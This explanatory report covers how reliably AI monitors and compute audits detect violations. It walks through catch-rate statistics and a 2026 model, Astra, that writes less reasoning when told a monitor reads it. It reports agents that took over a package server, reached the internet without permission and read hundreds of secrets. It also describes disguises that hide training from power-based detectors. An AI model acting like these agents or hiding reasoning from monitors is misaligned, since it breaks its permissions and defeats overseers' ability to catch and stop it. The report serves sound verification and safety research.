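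OpenAI summarises many of its monitoring tests with a score that multiplies the detection probability by the share of innocent cases the monitor clears. The score is useful for comparing models, but it obscures the number of false alarms. A monitor with 90% detection scores 89.9% if its false alarm rate is 0.1%, and 89.1% if the rate is 1%. Over a million innocent actions, the higher rate produces 9,000 more false alarms.

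### Estimating the total from two detectors

The other method uses real violations. Two detectors search the same activity separately, and the overlap between their findings indicates how much both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next.

Suppose detector A finds 40 violations, detector B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, so its detection probability appears to be 60%. If its 30 finds are 60% of all violations, the total is 50:

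total ≈ (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together the detectors found 46 different violations, so about 4 escaped both. A's detection probability is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that B is as likely to find a violation that A missed as one that A caught. This assumption fails when some violations are hard for both detectors to find. Suppose another 50 violations leave no trace in the log that both detectors read. The counts of 40, 30 and 24 and the estimate of 50 stay the same, but the true total is 100, and the two detectors together missed 54 violations.

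Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If A reads network traffic and B reads written reasoning, each may mostly catch violations that the other rarely catches, so the overlap is small and the estimate rises. False alarms also raise the estimate. If the 6 cases that only B flagged were all innocent, B found 24 real violations, all of which A also found, and the estimate falls from 50 to 40. Someone therefore has to confirm each case before counting it.

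Shared blind spots are probably the bigger concern for AI monitors, because developers often build several monitors on similar models. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing detectors that use different evidence and by estimating each kind of violation separately. She should still report the total as a probable minimum.

### Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor

A catch rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing from the evidence it leaves.

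The main reason is that Astra writes less. In OpenAI's tests, its reasoning was shorter than Sol's, often omitted the evidence a monitor needed, and was sometimes empty. Comparing passages of equal length removed much of the gap, but not all of it. On certain health questions, for instance, a hint changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the hint.

Astra also wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. In the decoy test, OpenAI told Astra to attack and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to hide anything. The catch rate of the monitor that read only reasoning fell well below 100%, and some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning. The monitor that also read actions still caught every attack.

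Monitors that read only actions did better overall on Astra than on Sol, but not always because Astra was more open. In one test, both models secretly leaked confidential figures, and the monitors did better on Astra because it hid the figures less skillfully.

A monitor has less to read when a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the OpenAI system card, AISI estimated that Astra's 50% time horizon on competition maths problems without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk of missed violations may be largely confined to those that need little written reasoning. That category will grow if later models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

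Outsiders may have even less information. AISI planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning for monitoring during cyber evaluations, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated attacks.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. Some of the evidence depends on monitoring. On replayed coding tasks, for example, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If it caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, almost the same. Those catch rates are hypothetical, and serious violations may be visible enough in Astra's actions for the real rates to be close. Still, a developer needs to measure the catch rate for each model before comparing them by their flags.

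Some outside experts worry more about future models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several of them because other companies might extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and is still investigating the cause. It has warned that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

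### Delay between a violation and its discovery

A detection probability should be stated with a time limit. If a violation does its damage on the first day, a monitor that finds 80% of violations within an hour can prevent some of that damage, while a review that finds 95% after three months cannot. The delay also includes the time people take to notice an alarm, recognise what it means and stop the activity.

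| Incident in 2026 | Occurred | Developer's discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal package server | From 26 June | Alert on 27 June, takeover recognised on 5 July | Described in OpenAI's report of 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
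| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Earliest in April | Review that began on 23 July | 30 July |

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

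Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The monitor raised an alarm about the activity of 27 June, so a catch rate based on the usual definition of detection would count it as a success, although the agents kept control of the server for another week.

The alert of 19 July came eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems, and was triggered by different activity inside OpenAI's own network. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage and took full control of a host machine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,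 separately examined the agents' conduct over six days on OpenAI's premises.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than a test on new cases, because OpenAI refined its detection methods with knowledge of this incident. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would have raised that week, or whether staff would have stopped the run.

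Anthropic took much longer to discover its breaches. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar points out that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught these cases.

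### Why known incidents cannot give a miss rate

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of unknown cases. The rate would be 12% if there were 50 cases in all and 90% if there were 440, and the list is equally consistent with either total.

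The count also depends on who looks for incidents and who publishes them. One company's disclosure led another to search its records, so a rise in known incidents may reflect more searching rather than more violations. The average recorded delay has a similar bias because it includes only incidents that someone has found, so it leaves out a violation from April that is still undiscovered.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, which is a minimum rate for those runs because Anthropic's review may have missed some. Anthropic has since raised the count to four, and a new scan found the same four and no others of similar or worse severity. Two searches of the same transcripts by the same company can easily miss the same incidents, so the two-detector formula's estimate of four incidents in total, with none missed, is too optimistic. Even if the four were a fair sample of such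 incidents, finding all four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection probability as low as 47%. A more informative test would be to give the transcripts to investigators who did not know about the four incidents and count how many they found.

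## Audits of declared computing power

At a known data centre, an auditor can try to account for how every chip's time was used. She multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtracts the chip-hours used for work she has verified, and asks whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting.

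The site in the earlier example has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. They provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 6.9 million, or 7.9%, of them. If the auditor verifies 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 4.4 million are too few for such a run. But if the chips could work twice as fast, the run would need only 3.5 million chip-hours and would fit in the unverified time. The auditor should therefore assume the fastest rate that the chips could sustain. She should also add up the unverified hours across sites, because two such sites would together have 8.8 million, enough for the run.

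### Counting the chips

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its AI chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could be done immediately wherever inspectors have access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits are not yet feasible. They would add short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

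A count of the declared chips establishes how much computing they could do, if the inspectors saw every hall and recognised every AI chip. Between visits, servers around the world could check the chips' locations by sending them signals and timing the replies, since the delay limits how far away each chip can be. Someone who extracted a chip's secret signing key could send its replies from elsewhere, so Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

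### What a power meter can rule out

An operator controls its chips and their software, so it might falsify the activity figures the chips report. A separate meter on the power supply avoids this problem, but the auditor then has to infer the number of operations from the energy used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this method on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format (the type of number the chip calculates with and its size in bits) and by a factor of 1.9 with the values the chip multiplied. A meter records only total energy, so it can give the same reading for a few operations that each use a lot of energy as for many that each use little.

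They calculated β, the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record cannot rule out, as a share of the declared kind of work that the machine could do at full capacity. Hidden work has to fit within both the unexplained energy and the unused time, so β is the smaller of two limits:

β = min[ h(H − L)/E + b, (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. For the A100, the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation, H and L, were 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules, and the lowest energy per hidden operation, E, was 0.51 picojoules. The allowance for uncertainty about idle power and other overheads, b, was about 0.26, and the speed of hidden work relative to declared work, γ, was 2. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, both limits come to 1.16. The meter then cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the whole machine could do in the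 declared format, because the hidden work may use a faster format.

The figure of 1.16 is a worst case in which every uncertainty favours the operator at once. In test runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity without using more energy than the declared work could explain. The true limit for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Extra information narrows the gap. Each row below keeps the information from the rows above it.

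| What the auditor knows or assumes | Hidden computing she cannot rule out (β) |
|---|---|
| The declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in active use throughout | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work helps only if the auditor knows the chip's clock speed, which affects its energy use. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock, and without its speed, β stays near 1. All the measurements come from A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a facility with many chips. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much computing took place at a site.

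### Telling training from inference

Power readings may be more useful for identifying the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference (running a finished model to answer requests) usually has no such rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that the same team built for this pattern. The detector divides a five-minute power record into short frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the sequence of frequencies with the best total score, subtracting points for large jumps, so it can follow a rhythm that slowly drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, it caught at least 96% of training runs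 with a 1% false alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. The team therefore combined the windows into a single test of the whole run, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Only one of the eight simulated kinds of disguise, extreme variation in the amount of work per training step, defeated the detector in most windows. The strongest version hid training in 73% of them. A day of monitoring would have caught nearly every run if the windows were independent, but it caught only 87%, because some runs had a rhythm that stayed hard to detect all day. The test would never have raised an alarm for 25 of the 200 runs, no matter how long it continued. The disguise, however, required 93% more compute to reach the same result in small-scale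 training.

An alarm shows a training-like rhythm in power use, but other work, including large batches of inference, can produce one too. If the rules allow small training runs, an alarm does not show whether a run exceeds the permitted size. Equipment that stores energy between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and some operators may install it simply to protect the grid. The team has not yet tested the detector on a real facility.

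Sensors closer to the chip give more detailed measurements but are harder to install at scale. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) attached a power probe to a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. The method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. This figure combines misses and false alarms, so it does not show how often the method misses training.

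Software readings from the chip are easier to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier based on these readings against 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues report that its accuracy was 98.2% on ordinary workloads but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised ones. An auditor would also have to trust readings from chips that the operator controls.

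### Re-running logged work

The most direct way to check a declared computation is to repeat part of it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed using chips that log their activity for later inspection, and Scher and Thiergart credit him with the idea of re-running part of the declared work. Proof of learning, a 2021 scheme, had already applied re-running to training. The developer saves copies of the model at different stages, called checkpoints, and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some checkpoints and checks that it leads from one to the next.

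Researchers later showed that a dishonest developer could forge records that passed such checks. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running is still an open problem.

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training in scientific research, makes cheating harder by choosing the samples late:

1. The scientist divides the run into short segments. For each one, she records the starting state of the model, the data it used and the final weights.
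2. She computes a cryptographic fingerprint of these records and publishes it, so she cannot change them later without detection.
3. The verifier then draws segments at random, using a random number that did not exist when the scientist published the fingerprint.
4. He re-runs those segments and measures how far his final weights are from hers, relative to how much the weights changed during the segment.

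The scientist cannot prepare only the segments that she expects the verifier to check. The verifier has to allow some difference in the results, because repeated training rarely gives exactly the same weights. If he allows too much, some forgeries will pass, and if he allows too little, honest runs will fail. Even a perfect match shows only that the recorded training happened as described. The scientist could still have trained another model without recording it.

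### How many checks an auditor needs

Suppose a fraction q of the logged work is in violation, and a check recognises a violation with probability d. A random check then catches one with probability qd. The probability that n independent checks catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries in the log are violations, 300 perfect checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If each check has only a 50% chance of detecting a violation when it examines one, the overall chance falls to 78%, and the auditor needs 598 checks to get back to 95%.

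| Share of logged work in violation | 300 checks, d = 1 | 300 checks, d = 0.5 | 3,000 checks, d = 1 | 3,000 checks, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% | 26% | 14% |
| None, because the violation is not in the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The number of random checks needed to bound a violation rate does not depend on the size of the log. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. The operator could use 100 chips to produce about 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation happened as claimed without revealing the data. If the auditor chose the requests at random and every proof was valid, she could rule out a violation rate above 0.028% for that day.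 That rate would still allow about 4.8 million violations, so verifying compliance with a rule that forbids even a single use would require much stronger evidence.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one item. At the 10,000-chip site, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7.9% of the year's chip-hours, so 37 perfect checks of random chip-hours would have a 95% chance of catching it. If the log lists the run as one job among 100,000, 37 checks of random jobs would almost certainly miss it.

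The value of d depends on the kind of violation. Re-running might reliably expose a false record of which model ran, but a forbidden use of a permitted model would match its record, so someone has to recognise that the use was forbidden. As with monitors, the auditor should plant known violations of each kind and estimate d separately for each.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose technical faults cause one re-run in 1,000 at a compliant site to give a different result. An audit of 300 checks then has a 26% chance of finding at least one mismatch there, and an audit of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the auditor treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. But if violators could easily blame technical faults, the threat of detection would deter them less. He therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to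 investigate a mismatch.

Cankaya argues that an audit can deter cheating without catching every violation. A party has reason not to cheat secretly if the probability of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds its expected gain. The loss has to be at least 1.3 times the gain if the detection probability is 78%, and about seven times the gain if it is 14%.

### MIRI's design for a complete log

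Sampling the log cannot detect work that was never logged, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the log is complete. Cankaya's design is meant to provide that evidence for two rival states that do not trust each other's chips.

The servers are divided into groups whose only links to the outside pass through network taps, devices that copy traffic. Each tap sends the auditor cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, while the operator keeps the data. The auditor later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure room at the data centre. There, at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party, repeat the work and compare their results. Nothing leaves the room except a short verdict, which is released only if the results agree.

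An operator fails the audit outright if the data are missing or do not match their fingerprint. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different output, the record may be false, the equipment may have failed, or the chips may have done other work. The two sides then have to investigate.

The evidence that a declaration is complete comes from the network traffic. If every message that leaves the servers is the result of declared work on recorded inputs, the results of undeclared work cannot get out, provided that guards, enclosures and filters block other routes out of the building, such as radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks leaks through these routes can realistically be reduced to less than a kilobit per second, but not to zero.

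To repeat a computation exactly, the operator also has to record the chip type, the model weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Small differences in any of these can change how the chips round numbers. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding for a small, 4-billion-parameter model, using software he has not yet optimised for speed.

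Parts of the system already exist, such as the network taps that stock exchanges and telecommunications companies use. Cankaya's *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap designed to help prove that no undeclared work ran on a cluster, with results that both sides can check. But engineers still have to build versions that could withstand a hostile state and test them by attacking them, and Cankaya does not know what share of a data centre's traffic would be easy to reproduce. Training is also harder to cover than inference, because the taps must either surround a much larger group of machines or handle the very fast links between them. He calls the paper a working draft and says its account of possible attacks is underdeveloped.

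*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical that such systems could restrict monitored chips to inference. It argues that governments would need at least one of three things: proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computing, memory wipes every few minutes, or re-running accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic unexplained. Current prototypes leave about 1% unexplained. The original version found no prototype that met any of these standards, but a later edit called some of the standards feasible and expected prototypes within months. Limits on communication between machines constrain pretraining more than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

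### The debate over Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes combining these methods to let monitored data centres continue inference while making training much slower. The plan would limit communication between groups of chips, wipe their memory regularly and re-run samples of their traffic.

One critic objected that re-running proves which program ran but not whether it was training a model. One of the plan's authors replied that the auditor would check the program against a list of approved models and inference programs. This makes the auditor's task much simpler, provided someone has examined the programs before approving them.

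The critic also worried that an audit could expose secrets. An auditor who trusts the machine that repeats the work can be confident in the result, but that machine might leak the operator's methods and users' messages. If the operator supplies the machine instead, the secrets are safer, but the auditor can check less about the program. The plan's author agreed that leaks were a potential problem and that how much information could escape was an open question.

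Memory wipes were also disputed. They are meant to delete anything an operator has secretly stored, such as a partly trained model. In an early test, wiping one rack of servers took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. The author suggested keeping the slow storage drives outside the racks, which he thought would cut the time to about 43 minutes. That would still be too slow to meet the standard of a wipe every few minutes.

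The two also discussed whether zero-knowledge proofs could replace trusted machines. In the critic's small experiments, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation. He argued that this could still be practical because the operator would need to prove only a tiny random sample. The author accepted that he had overlooked sampling, but later reported experts' concern that long inputs would increase the overhead by several more orders of magnitude. The critic questioned why the proof would need to cover the whole input, and they did not resolve this. The author also noted that errors in earlier proof systems had let people prove false statements without detection.

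### What a regulator can claim

If inspectors have access to a site, a regulator can already report how many AI chips they counted on a given date. For a small site, that count may be enough to rule out a large training run. For example, 100 Nvidia H100 chips running all year at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly their peak rate with 8-bit numbers, would perform about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The regulator could say that these chips alone did not perform a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that year, whatever the operator used them for.

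At a larger site, the regulator also needs evidence of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively ready for use, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they would reveal it. A regulator can report what these sources said, but if they mention no violation, it has no measured probability that these methods would have detected one.

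An auditor with today's prototypes and a cooperative developer could re-run a random sample of logged work. If 300 random chip-hours all matched their records, she could say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the logged chip-hours had false records, assuming her check catches every false record. If tests with planted violations showed it caught only half, the limit would be about 2%. Both limits would apply only to logged chip-hours. She could also report that a power-based classifier detected no sign of training, but she should add that its published detection rates come from simulations or single chips.

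A regulator would need field trials before it could claim that no undeclared training took place at a large site. Researchers would have to test power meters on real training runs across many chips, and measure false alarms during months of ordinary inference at the same site. They would also have to install network taps on working servers and measure how much of the traffic they could reproduce. In both trials, a separate team should try to hide training runs of known size, so that the regulator can publish a detection probability for each run size and method of disguise.

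## Undeclared computing power and shrinking thresholds

Checks at declared data centres cannot rule out a forbidden training run somewhere else. A claim about a whole country therefore also depends on the chance of finding an undeclared site, which depends heavily on the site's size. A complex that needs its own substation is hard to hide, but a shipping container full of AI chips looks much like any other container.

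*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers sites ranging from 100,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity equal to that many Nvidia H100 chips) down to 100. It compares finding hidden chips with keeping monitored chips within the rules and ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

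### What searchers can distinguish at each size

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW of electricity and must shed as much heat, so its cooling equipment is the most useful sign in a satellite image. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps data centres, also looks for rows of backup generators and substations, although in China a plain building often covers the substation.

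| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Who else uses power like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and supermarkets | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
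| 100 | 100 kW | Units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings | Millions of mid-size US businesses |

Power records can reveal a steady load of 10 MW, but not whether AI chips are using it. Searchers also need the electricity company's cooperation to obtain the records. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites but, unlike satellites, need the country's permission to fly over it.

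Human sources include whistleblowers, intelligence agents, building permits and sales records. They can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. They also become less useful as sites shrink, because a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. They do not estimate a detection probability for any size.

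### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller sites (1.2, 0.5, 3.2 and 0.5 MW).

The reported true positive rate above 10 MW is 100%, but the number of sites it is based on is not given. Without that number, nobody can calculate how high a detection probability the result supports. If a classifier recognises all n sites in a random sample, the 95% lower limit on its detection probability is 0.05^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for a run of clean trials.

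| Sites above 10 MW in the sample, all recognised | 95% lower limit on detection | Sites missed per 1,000 at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 451 |
| 10 | 74% | 259 |
| 20 | 86% | 139 |
| 59 | 95% | about 50 |
| 299 | 99% | about 10 |

A perfect score on 10 sites would therefore still be consistent with the classifier missing a quarter of such sites. The misses below 10 MW are also weak evidence, since four misses in four attempts are consistent with a detection probability of up to 53%. The largest missed site was 3.2 MW, and no site in the sample fell between that size and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in this range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also have an economic reason for placing the limit near 10 MW, since large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW.

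They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. There is also reason to expect worse results in practice, because the sample consisted of data centres that someone had already identified and so excluded any whose owners had hidden them successfully.

Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of a million buildings will produce about 10,000 false alarms to investigate. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, though this was probably an undercount. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false alarm rate for Clymer's classifier.

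Epoch AI's search of satellite images, permits and news gives some idea of how hard it is to find and measure data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the search had covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power by November 2025. Epoch AI warned that it might be missing many data centres below 100 MW, which is ten times the classifier's limit. It was looking for the largest sites, so this does not show that sites between 10 and 100 MW are undetectable. The size of a known site can also be uncertain, because Epoch AI estimates power use from the cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity can be half or twice its estimate.

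A limit in megawatts also allows more computing power each year as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, or about 8,400 for every 10 MW. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects the same site to have 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 22,900 for every 10 MW. A site just under the limit could then hold nearly three times as much computing power as it can today.

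### Sites that someone is trying to hide

A state that wants to hide a data centre can remove many of the signs that searchers rely on. If the site generates its own electricity, the power company has no record of it. An ordinary industrial building or a mine can conceal much of the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They call their evidence on concealment very uncertain.

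Satellite images and power records can plausibly be treated as independent when nobody is hiding anything, so a site missed by one method may still show up in the other. But a state that plans a secret site will try to defeat both methods at once, so their misses will tend to overlap. Monitoring network traffic is unlikely to reveal the sites that both methods miss, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the site. Vibration sensors could help confirm an underground site, but only after someone suspects it and places the sensors nearby.

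*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training run hidden in sealed pods on the seabed. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, which would take 75 to 100 pods with a capacity of 2 MW each. No underwater pod has independently been shown to support 2 MW. Microsoft's best-documented pod used 240 kW and had no AI chips.

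Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. Fixing some of the common faults requires a person to reseat or clean a part by hand. A wealthy state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays.

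The chance of detecting such a site would change over its lifetime:

- **During construction**, searchers would have their best opportunity. Teague and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and only a small number of shipyards can make the pods. Satellites can follow both.
- **During operation**, neither ordinary nor radar satellites could detect the pods directly. The waste heat would probably be undetectable at the surface except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 km away, which would usually mean placing them inside the country's territorial waters. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone would not identify a data centre.
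- **During maintenance**, ships would probably have to return repeatedly, and satellites could detect them.

A search that began after construction would miss the best opportunity to find pods. If an agreement were signed in 2027, its surveillance of shipyards could not be relied on to find pods installed in 2026.

Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites much less likely than disguised industrial buildings or underground halls, where technicians can reach the equipment and deliveries attract less attention. They think these land sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they are running, but much easier to build unnoticed. They give no detection probability for any of the three. Their conclusion that underwater sites are unlikely is therefore mainly about what a violator would choose, and offers little reassurance about hidden data centres in general. An auditor has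 to judge her search by how well it would detect the kind of site a violator would prefer.

### Counting chips from the factory

Searchers can also start with the number of chips that manufacturers have made and try to account for each one. Because few companies make advanced AI chips, the total is easier to establish than the number of hidden buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

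Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Most of the remaining chips could be in the server rooms of ordinary companies that never published their purchases. The remainder is therefore not evidence that anyone has a million hidden chips, and there is no reason to think that one owner has them all.

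But the remainder is not a reliable upper limit either, because investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, in specific buildings. At least 12.6 million therefore had a known owner but were not in a building it had identified. A government or company could move some of these to a secret site without changing the number of chips traced to an owner.

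Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, contains a possible example. Press reports said that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of these chips were diverted. Still, someone relying only on import records would have considered all 136,000 accounted for.

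Epoch AI's main estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts from publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the amount each probably sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips directly.

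The first method needs a detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes a rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly because researchers have estimated rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, the estimate would range from 375,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at an 80% detection rate to 3 million at 10%. The result therefore depends far more on the assumed rate than on the known cases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says its findings on diverted chips "almost certainly understate" the true volume because it examined only six months of government records.

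Many of the smuggled chips are probably in use at ordinary Chinese companies. They are evidence that large numbers of chips can reach buyers despite export controls, but not that anyone has assembled them at a secret site.

### A training run spread over many small sites

A violator might avoid large sites by dividing a training run among many small ones connected over the internet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances in AI. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The rule also counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together, so it already forbids a distributed run. But an inspector who found one site with 16 chips might be unable to tell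 that it belonged to a larger network.

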